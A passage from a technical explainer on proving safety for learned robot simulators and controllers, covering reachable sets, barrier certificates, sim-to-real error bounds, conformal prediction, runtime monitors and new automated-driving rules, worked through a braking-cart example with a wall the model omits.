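| Original | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 times as long | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 times as long | 1.9 | 18.6 | 6.2 |

The medians for the controller make the results look better than they are, because they exclude cases where the calculated set became infinitely large. This happened in 42% of cases without splitting and 24% with splitting.

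Shen and Chou reduced the looseness of the reachable sets by adding a penalty on the sets' total width to the usual prediction error during training. The resulting models had much tighter sets and only slightly worse predictions. Their planner also penalises plans whose reachable sets break a constraint, but it doesn't forbid them, so an engineer who needs a guarantee still has to check the reachable set of the chosen plan.

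All of this work guarantees that the reachable set contains every state the model can produce from the permitted starts. Shen and Chou state that this guarantee applies to the learned dynamics. They also name contact as a remaining difficulty. For example, suppose the cart is between 7.5 and 7.9, moving right at speed 2 with no push, and the simulator includes the wall at 8. From some of these positions the cart stops at the wall, and from the rest it keeps moving at 1.94. A single box around both outcomes must include every speed from 0 to 1.94, although none of the speeds in between can occur. The verifier can avoid this by treating contact and no contact as separate cases, but the number of cases may double at every step.

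Reachability analysis is a common choice for learned controllers. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) attributes this to the method's ability to scale, which comes with some loss of generality. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine reachability analysis with measured prediction errors to get a probabilistic guarantee about the real system. They tested their method on seven control problems, including lane following and drone flight.

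### Barrier certificates

A reachable-set calculation normally stops at a chosen horizon. A barrier certificate can cover every future step without calculating any of them. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state.
2. B(s) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 at every next state s′ that the permitted inputs and disturbances can produce.

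B is at most zero at the start, and the third condition keeps it at most zero after every step. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never enters one.

Suppose the braking cart must never go past position 7. It starts at position 6 or further left, with a speed of at most 2 in either direction. One certificate is

B(x, v) = x + 0.5 × max(v, 0) − 7

At the start, B is at most 6 + 1 − 7 = 0. Past position 7, B is positive. For the third condition, recall that braking gives v′ = 0.82v and therefore x′ = x + 0.082v. If the cart is moving right, the new value of B is

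x + 0.082v + 0.5 × 0.82v − 7 = x + 0.492v − 7

which is no more than the old value, x + 0.5v − 7. If the cart is moving left, its position decreases and it keeps moving left, so B decreases as well. The cart therefore never passes 7, no matter how long it runs. The braking action also stays within the motor's limits, because the speed never exceeds 2.

For a continuous-time system, Li and colleagues use a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. They require dh/dt ≥ −αh for some α > 0 throughout the safe set. This makes e^(αt)h non-decreasing, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). A system that starts with h above zero can approach the edge but never reach it.

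When networks define the controller, the dynamics or B, checking the third condition by hand is impractical. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but the states with B(s) ≤ 0 rarely form a box. Li and colleagues solve this problem for stability proofs, and their method also works here. The engineer picks a surrounding box and uses the verifier to prove, for every state in it, that either B(s) > 0 or the next state has B(s′) ≤ 0 and is still in the box. The next state must stay in the box because the verifier has checked nothing outside it.

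### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no upper limit. If gusts follow a normal distribution, for example, an extremely strong one is always possible, so often no useful set of states is completely safe. The engineer can instead try to show that failure is unlikely.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) warn in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that limiting the risk at each step isn't enough, because small risks accumulate. An independent 0.1% risk at each step becomes a 7.7% risk over 80 steps.

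A probabilistic barrier certificate limits the total risk. B must now be at least 0 everywhere, at most b at every start and at least 1 at every unsafe state. From any safe state, its expected value may rise by at most c in one step. Then

P(the system enters an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ b + cT

To see why, suppose the process stops at the first unsafe state, or at step T if there is none. The expected value of B starts at b or less and rises by at most c per step, so it is at most b + cT at the end. At that point, B is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe and at least 0 in every other run, so the probability of becoming unsafe is at most the expected value of B, and therefore at most b + cT.

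Suppose independent gusts with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02 change the braking cart's velocity at every step, and any speed of 1 or more is unsafe. If B = v², its expected next value is 0.6724v² + 0.0004, so c can be 0.0004. For a cart that starts at rest, the probability of reaching speed 1 within 80 steps is then at most 80 × 0.0004 = 3.2%. This bound is valid but very loose. The speed usually stays below about 0.1, so the true probability is far smaller. Much of the work is finding a function B that gives a tighter bound.

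### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Instead of guessing a certificate, an engineer can have a program search for one:

1. A learner proposes a certificate, or a controller and a certificate together.
2. A verifier tries to prove the conditions for every permitted state.
3. If the proof succeeds, the search ends.
4. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the learner adds it to its data and proposes again.

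For the braking cart, the learner chooses the number c in B = x + c × max(v, 0) − 7. It first tries c = 0, and the verifier returns a counterexample: a cart at position 7 with velocity 1, which moves to 7.082. The learner then tries c = 0.3, and the verifier returns position 6.7 with velocity 1, where B rises from 0 to 0.028. At c = 0.5, the verifier proves by the calculation above that no counterexample exists.

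The loop may never finish, because the learner's family of functions may not contain a valid certificate, or the verifier may run out of time before confirming a valid one. Li and colleagues list this method alongside certified training, which teaches a network to satisfy bounds that a verifier can calculate.

Random tests can replace the verifier in the loop, but they don't prove that the certificate is valid. Suppose the learner proposes c = 0.45, which is slightly too small and which the verifier would reject. A cart at position 6.1 with velocity 2 has B = 0 and would count as safe, but it comes to rest at about 7.01. Such states form a very thin strip, so if a test draws positions uniformly between −3 and 7 and velocities between 0 and 2, only one state in 10,000 breaks the third condition. A test of 1,000 states would accept the certificate about 90% of the time.

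The earlier loop in which a language model revises its simulator also relies on a sampled test. A verifier could not replace that test because it would need equations for the real system.

### A correct proof about the wrong cart

Suppose the cart carries a tall load that stays upright if the velocity changes by no more than 0.5 in any step, and a controller keeps the speed at or below 4.2. In the mode-blind simulator,

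|v′ − v| = 0.1 × |3a − 0.3v| ≤ 0.1 × (3 + 0.3 × 4.2) = 0.426

This holds for every action, every position and every speed up to 4.2, so the load never falls. The proof is correct, and any sound verifier would accept it.

The real cart then hits the wall at speed 4.2 and stops in one step. That change in speed is almost ten times the proven limit of 0.43, and the load falls. The proof was correct, but it applied only to a cart on a clear track.

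Reachable sets fail in the same way. From position 7.9 and velocity 4.2, the mode-blind simulator's next position lies between 8.28 and 8.34 and its next velocity between 3.77 and 4.37, whatever the action. The real cart ends up at position 8 with velocity 0, so the reachable set contains every state the simulator can produce but not the state the cart reaches. Tighter bounds or a faster solver would not help.

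Planners that use learned simulators often depend on this missing information. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a planner that has no separate collision check because its learned model represents obstacles only by predicting no motion into them. The paper warns that reaching the goal in the model does not guarantee success on the real system, and the planner relies on replanning to correct the model's errors.

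An engineer could allow for the simulator's errors by including them as a disturbance, if there were evidence of how large they can be. To cover the error at the wall, the disturbance would have to allow a velocity error of about 4.4 in a single step. If a disturbance that large were allowed at every position, it would be impossible to prove that the load stays upright, even for a cart parked far from the wall.

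## Bounding the gap between the model and the real system

A proof about a simulator also holds for the real cart if the real cart never does anything that the simulator rules out. Engineers call this relation conformance. To achieve it, they usually add an error allowance to the simulator, so that it predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. The simulator f̂ conforms to the real system on a region if, for every state s and action a in that region,

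real next state = f̂(s, a) + d, for some error d in the allowed set D

### How a proof carries over

Suppose the real state at some step lies in the reachable set of the simulator with its error allowance. The next real state equals the simulator's prediction plus some error in D, and the reachable-set calculation includes every error in D, so the next reachable set contains the next real state. The real system also starts inside the first set, so by induction the sets contain the real state at every step. If none of them overlaps the unsafe states, the real system is safe too.

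A larger allowance makes the sets larger and the proof harder. Take the earlier braking cart, which starts at position 6 or further left with a speed of at most 2 and must never pass 7. Suppose the real velocity after each step can differ from the predicted 0.82v by up to e. In the worst case, the error pushes the cart to the right every time:

| Allowed velocity error per step (e) | Highest possible position within 80 steps |
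|---|---|
| 0 | 6.91 |
| 0.001 | 6.95 |
| 0.01 | 7.33 |

With an allowance of 0.01, the reachable set passes position 7 at step 23, so the proof covers only the first 2.2 seconds. Any allowance above zero also rules out a proof for all future time, because a constant error would keep the cart drifting to the right. A controller that corrected the cart's position as well as its speed could prevent this.

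The simulator has to conform to the real system only in states that system can reach. The mode-blind simulator is exact to the left of the wall, and the braking cart never passes position 7, so a proof that uses this simulator is valid for a real cart with a wall at 8. The earlier proof about the tall load failed because its controller let the cart reach the wall.

An even weaker condition is enough for the method in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), which gives each state a safety value that falls as the system gets closer to danger. If the error bound holds along one whole contour of equal safety value, between the system's current value and the danger level, the safe controller can keep the system from crossing that contour, even if the bound fails elsewhere. The engineer still needs evidence that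 the bound holds at every state on the contour.

### How smoothness limits hidden errors

Smoothness is one source of evidence. A point z combines a position, a velocity and an action, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. A map has rate limit L, or Lipschitz constant L, if its outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between its inputs.

Suppose that both the real system f and the simulator f̂ have rate limit L. Between two points, each can change by at most L times the distance, so the error f − f̂ can change by at most 2L times the distance. If the error at z₀ has size η, then at any other point z

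error at z ≥ η − 2L × distance(z, z₀)

The error therefore exceeds the tolerance ε at every point closer to z₀ than (η − ε)/(2L). With this way of measuring distance, those points form a cube with side (η − ε)/L. In n dimensions, the volume of the region where the simulator is wrong is at least

((η − ε)/L)^n

The cart has three dimensions, so for an error of 4.2, a tolerance of 0.01 and a rate limit of 5.77, the cube has sides of (4.2 − 0.01)/5.77 ≈ 0.73 and a volume of about 0.38. If z₀ is close to a full push in either direction, part of the cube lies outside the range of possible actions, but at least half of it lies within.

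A large error in a smooth simulator therefore can't be confined to a tiny region, so a test that samples densely enough will find it. Aguilar Martín used this to derive a certificate for the cart's standard 40-rollout test. The certificate covers the states the cart can occupy one step after the start, combined with every possible action. In these states, the speed is at most 0.3 and the position is within about half a unit of zero.

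Aguilar Martín divided this region into 36 cells, each small enough that any two points in it are at most 0.363 apart, which is half the side of the cube. If the test puts at least one transition in every cell, each point in the region is within 0.363 of a tested point. The simulator's error anywhere in the region is then at most

0.01 + 2L × 0.363

For L = 5.77, this is 4.2.

Forty rollouts are very likely to reach every cell. From 20,000 random rollouts, Aguilar Martín estimated that a single rollout misses the hardest cell to reach with probability at most 0.814. The probability that 40 independent rollouts leave some cell empty is then at most 36 × 0.814^40, or about 1%. The steps within a rollout need not be independent for this bound to hold. Each of 400 simulated tests reached all 36 cells.

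So if the simulator and the real cart both have a rate limit of at most 5.77, then with 95% confidence, a simulator that passes cannot have an error of 4.2 in this region. The cart's equations have a rate limit of 1.27, so the certificate covers simulators that change up to 4.5 times as fast as the cart. The certificate is much less useful as an error allowance, because even for a simulator as smooth as the cart, the bound on the error is 0.93, nearly 100 times the largest allowance in the table above.

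Covering more states takes more rollouts. For positions and velocities between −1 and 1, the same 40 rollouts guarantee only that a tested point lies within a distance of 1.0. Reducing that distance to 0.5 would take 194 rollouts. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of variables. Cells 0.363 wide divide the range from −1 to 1 into six parts, so the cart's three dimensions would need 216 cells. A system with 12 state variables and one action would need about 13 billion.

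### Why an impact breaks the argument

No finite rate limit holds at the wall. Suppose two carts are moving right at speed 2 with no push, one at 7.8059 and the other at 7.8061. The first moves to 7.9999 and has a velocity of 1.94. The second would move to 8.0001, so it hits the wall and stops. A difference of 0.0002 in position leads to a difference of 1.94 in velocity, which is a rate of 9,700. If the carts start closer together, the rate is higher.

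The argument can still apply to a mode without such a jump. The output of a motor that stops responding above a certain command bends sharply but doesn't jump, so its rate limit is finite. A real wall also deforms slightly, so its rate limit might be finite but very large. With L = 1,000, the smallest region that could contain an error of 4.2 has a volume of less than a ten-millionth, and no practical test would be certain to sample it.

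The engineer must also know the rate limit of the real system, but recorded data cannot establish an upper limit. Recordings without a wall contact would suggest a rate limit of 1.27 for the whole track, which is correct near the start but wrong at the wall.

Aguilar Martín then measured how much of the planner's search fell in the certified region, counting every imagined step as a query to the simulator. With the mode-blind simulator, at most 1.9% of queries fell in the region, since that was the share in a box containing it, with positions and velocities between −1 and 1. A much larger box, with positions between −3 and 3 and velocities between −2 and 2, contained only 7.8%. When the planner used the true equations, the shares were similar, at 2.3% and 7.3%. The test is concentrated near the start, which a useful plan has to leave.

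### Measuring the gap by sampling

An engineer can avoid assumptions about smoothness by measuring the error on the real machine. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw a state and a command at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Run the real system and the model from that state with that command, and record the size of the difference.
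3. Repeat this N times independently and take the largest difference as the bound.
4. Add every error up to that size to the model, then check the controller in this enlarged model.

If N samples all fit under the bound, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new sample from the same distribution will also fit with probability at least 1 − ε. The bound covers too few cases only if every sample missed the worst fraction ε, so the earlier miss formula, (1 − ε)^N, applies. Covering 99% of cases with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 samples again.

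Akella and colleagues tried this on small wheeled robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium and on a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, a simple vehicle that has a position and a heading and can drive and turn. For the wheeled robots, the bound from 600 samples covered 99.5% of cases with 95% confidence, and 2,400 observations in total confirmed that it was large enough. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave 97% coverage.

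They then searched for controllers that avoided obstacles in the enlarged model and ran the chosen ones on the robots without further tuning. Every reported run succeeded, including 40 randomised tests of the wheeled robots and 10 of the four-legged one. These results are encouraging, but 40 successes rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and 10 successes only those above about 26%.

The guarantee also does not limit the size of the errors in the uncovered cases. On the cart, suppose that contacts make up 4 of every 3,200 transitions, as in the earlier sample, and the engineer draws one transition from each of 299 random rollouts. The draw will contain no contacts more than two times in three, and the measured bound for the mode-blind simulator will then be zero. The claim that at least 99% of random transitions have no error is true in that case, since more than 99.8% have none. But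 the same bound is wrong on 55 of 80 steps when the cart is pushed constantly to the right, as in the earlier example.

If the sample includes a contact, the bound rises to the size of the model's error at that contact. It may then be too large for any useful proof, but the engineer at least learns that something is wrong.

Small risks per step accumulate over a rollout here too. An independent 1% chance of exceeding the bound at each step becomes about 55% over 80 steps. To keep the sum of the risks over all 80 steps below 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer would need about 24,000 samples. Treating a whole rollout as one sample and recording its largest error needs far fewer samples. The largest error among 299 rollouts bounds the error in at least 99% of new rollouts from the same distribution, with the same confidence.

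The method Akella and colleagues use to check the controller can also miss the effect of a modelling error that always points the same way, as a real one may. They draw a new random error at each step of the simulation, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. For the braking cart, a constant velocity error of 0.01 adds 0.42 to the final position over 80 steps, whereas independent random errors of up to 0.01 in either direction typically shift it by about 0.03. Even from the worst starting state, the cart would pass 7 in only about one rollout in 1,000 with random errors, but the constant error takes it past 7 every time. A reachable-set calculation would include the constant error, because it covers every sequence of allowed errors.

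### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also turns measured errors into a bound, but it uses their ranks. The engineer measures the error in each of n calibration cases and sorts the n errors from smallest to largest. To cover a new case with probability 1 − α, the engineer rounds (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and uses the error with that rank as the bound.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank. With 99 calibration cases, for example, it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding all 99 calibration errors, so the largest calibration error is an upper bound on it with at least 99% probability.

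This takes 99 cases instead of 299 because the guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The bound from any one set of 99 can have a 37% chance of covering less than 99% of new cases. Akella and colleagues' method limits that chance to 5%, which is better for an engineer who will calibrate once and use the result for years.

Exchangeability usually fails once a planner uses the simulator. Suppose the engineer calibrates on 99 random rollouts of the cart with the wall at 8, using the largest error in each rollout and aiming for 95% coverage. Only 1.14% of such rollouts touch the wall, so the bound for the mode-blind simulator is zero in more than 99% of such calibrations. The bound is valid for random rollouts, but it would have covered none of the planner's 20 episodes, all of which touched the wall.

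Calibrating with the planner in control solves this problem, but on the cart each calibration rollout would then end in an impact. The engineer also has to collect new data after changing the simulator, the planner or the range of starting positions, because any of these changes can lead the cart to different states. Ma and colleagues combined reachability analysis with measured errors, and their probabilistic guarantees likewise depend on where the measurements came from.

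Calibration can also be applied to a predicted probability of safety. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), a learned world model forecasts future camera images and a second network estimates the probability that the vehicle will stay safe. Conformal calibration then adjusts the estimates so that, among cases with a predicted probability of 90%, about 90% turn out safe. The tests covered two simulated tasks and physical model cars.

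Mao and colleagues found that long forecasts can drift from the images used to train the safety network, which makes its risk estimates unreliable. They adapted the network to the new images during use, without labelling them as safe or unsafe, and this substantially lowered the false-positive rate when conditions changed. But the network cannot learn what happens at an unfamiliar wall this way, because unlabelled images do not show the outcome of an event that nobody has recorded.

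A well-calibrated predictor can also give poor warnings. A predictor that gave every random cart rollout a 1.14% chance of impact would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would not distinguish the rollouts that were about to hit the wall from the others.

### Choosing hardware tests with a model

When real runs are expensive, a model can help decide which conditions to test. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) first uses many simulations, with and without added noise, to find the conditions in which the model predicts failure. It then uses the real runs to test conditions the model predicts are safe, because a failure there reveals something missing from the model.

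Parashar and colleagues spread the first batch of real runs across these conditions, favoring runs that visit many different states. They use the results, together with the simulated failures, to train a risk predictor. They then choose further runs one at a time. Each run tests a condition that the current predictor rates as safe and that is far from the conditions already tested, and they use the result to update the predictor.

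The tests used a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block to a target and a small racing car that followed a set path. The arm's simulator modelled the contact between the block and the tool but left out the arm's own movement. The method predicted failures with 89% accuracy for the arm and 100% for the car, compared with 11% and 36% for a predictor based only on simulation.

These large gains show that exhaustive simulation can be a poor guide to a machine's failures. The method still assumes that nearby conditions have similar risks, so it can miss a small dangerous region between two safe tests. Each failure it finds also happens on the real machine, so the engineer should begin with conditions in which a failure would do little damage, even if they are less informative.

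### Whether a warning arrives in time

A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens during operation. It doesn't require a list of possible errors in advance, and it can hand control to a safer policy when the model becomes unreliable. But it can prevent an accident only if it detects the problem early enough for the machine to react.

Fisac and colleagues built such a monitor for a quadrotor, a four-rotor helicopter, that was learning to follow a changing target height. Their model treats unknown forces as a state-dependent disturbance. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function and its uncertainty from scattered measurements, to find a likely range for the disturbance at each height and speed. They then use reachability analysis to calculate from these ranges a safe set and a controller that keeps the quadrotor inside it.

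The safe controller takes over at the edge of the safe set, or when new measurements make it too unlikely that the true disturbance is still inside its estimated range. The second rule helped when a range based on only ten seconds of flight was too narrow. The measured disturbances kept approaching its limits, so the safe controller repeatedly pulled the quadrotor away from the ground until more data produced a better range.

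In the most relevant experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The fan stood on the ground and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the monitor, the safe controller took over before a collision and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. The monitor could warn in time because the error was already measurable at a safe height.

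The monitor gives no such warning for the cart. Under a constant full push right from position 0, it detects no error until the cart hits the wall at step 26. Aguilar Martín's planner avoids places where a prediction has failed, so it also has to touch the wall once before it can avoid it.

To stop before the wall, the cart would have to begin a full push left after step 20, when it is at about 5.2 and moving at about 4.6. It would then stop at about 7.7. If it started braking one step later, it would hit the wall at a speed of about 1.5, above the limit of 1 in the earlier safety requirement. So the warning has to arrive about six steps before the expected contact.

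Even a smooth obstacle might not give that much warning. By the Lipschitz argument, if the error reaches 4.2 at the obstacle and the rate limit is 1.27, the error must exceed 0.01 within 1.65 of the obstacle. A cart travelling at speed 5 covers that distance in just over three steps. If the rate limit is 5.77, the distance shrinks to 0.363, which the cart covers in less than one step. Sensor noise would shorten the warning further, because the monitor would have to ignore small errors.

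A range sensor would be a better safeguard here, since it can detect the wall before the cart's motion changes. Without one, the controller can fall back on the earlier slow approach in places the cart has not visited.

### Rules on virtual tests for automated driving

Vehicle makers who want to use simulation as safety evidence now face formal requirements. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require a manufacturer to:

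- run an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life;
- ensure that its test environments, including virtual testing tools, meet strict credibility criteria;
- demonstrate a sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials;
- monitor and report the vehicles' performance after deployment, and record safety-relevant data.

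The system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. WAM expected the rules to enter into force within about a month of adoption, but an AI-generated summary on the page of The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The forum adopted two separate regulations, so the dates may refer to different ones.

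Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, explains that the rules use a safety case rather than a single pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This approach is sensible because the cart's acceptance test shows how easily a faulty simulator can meet a fixed numerical target. However, it leaves a great deal to the judgment of the authority that reviews the argument.

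The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, require a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests to show that its simulation tools are credible. The evidence includes documentation of the tools' assumptions and limits, and a comparison of their results with physical tests.

Comparing the model with physical tests can reveal errors only in the situations tested, so it could not expose a wall missing from the model if no track run reached that wall. Monitoring after deployment would eventually reveal the wall, but probably through a collision. The safety case therefore needs to justify the choice of physical tests as well as report how closely the model's results agree with them.
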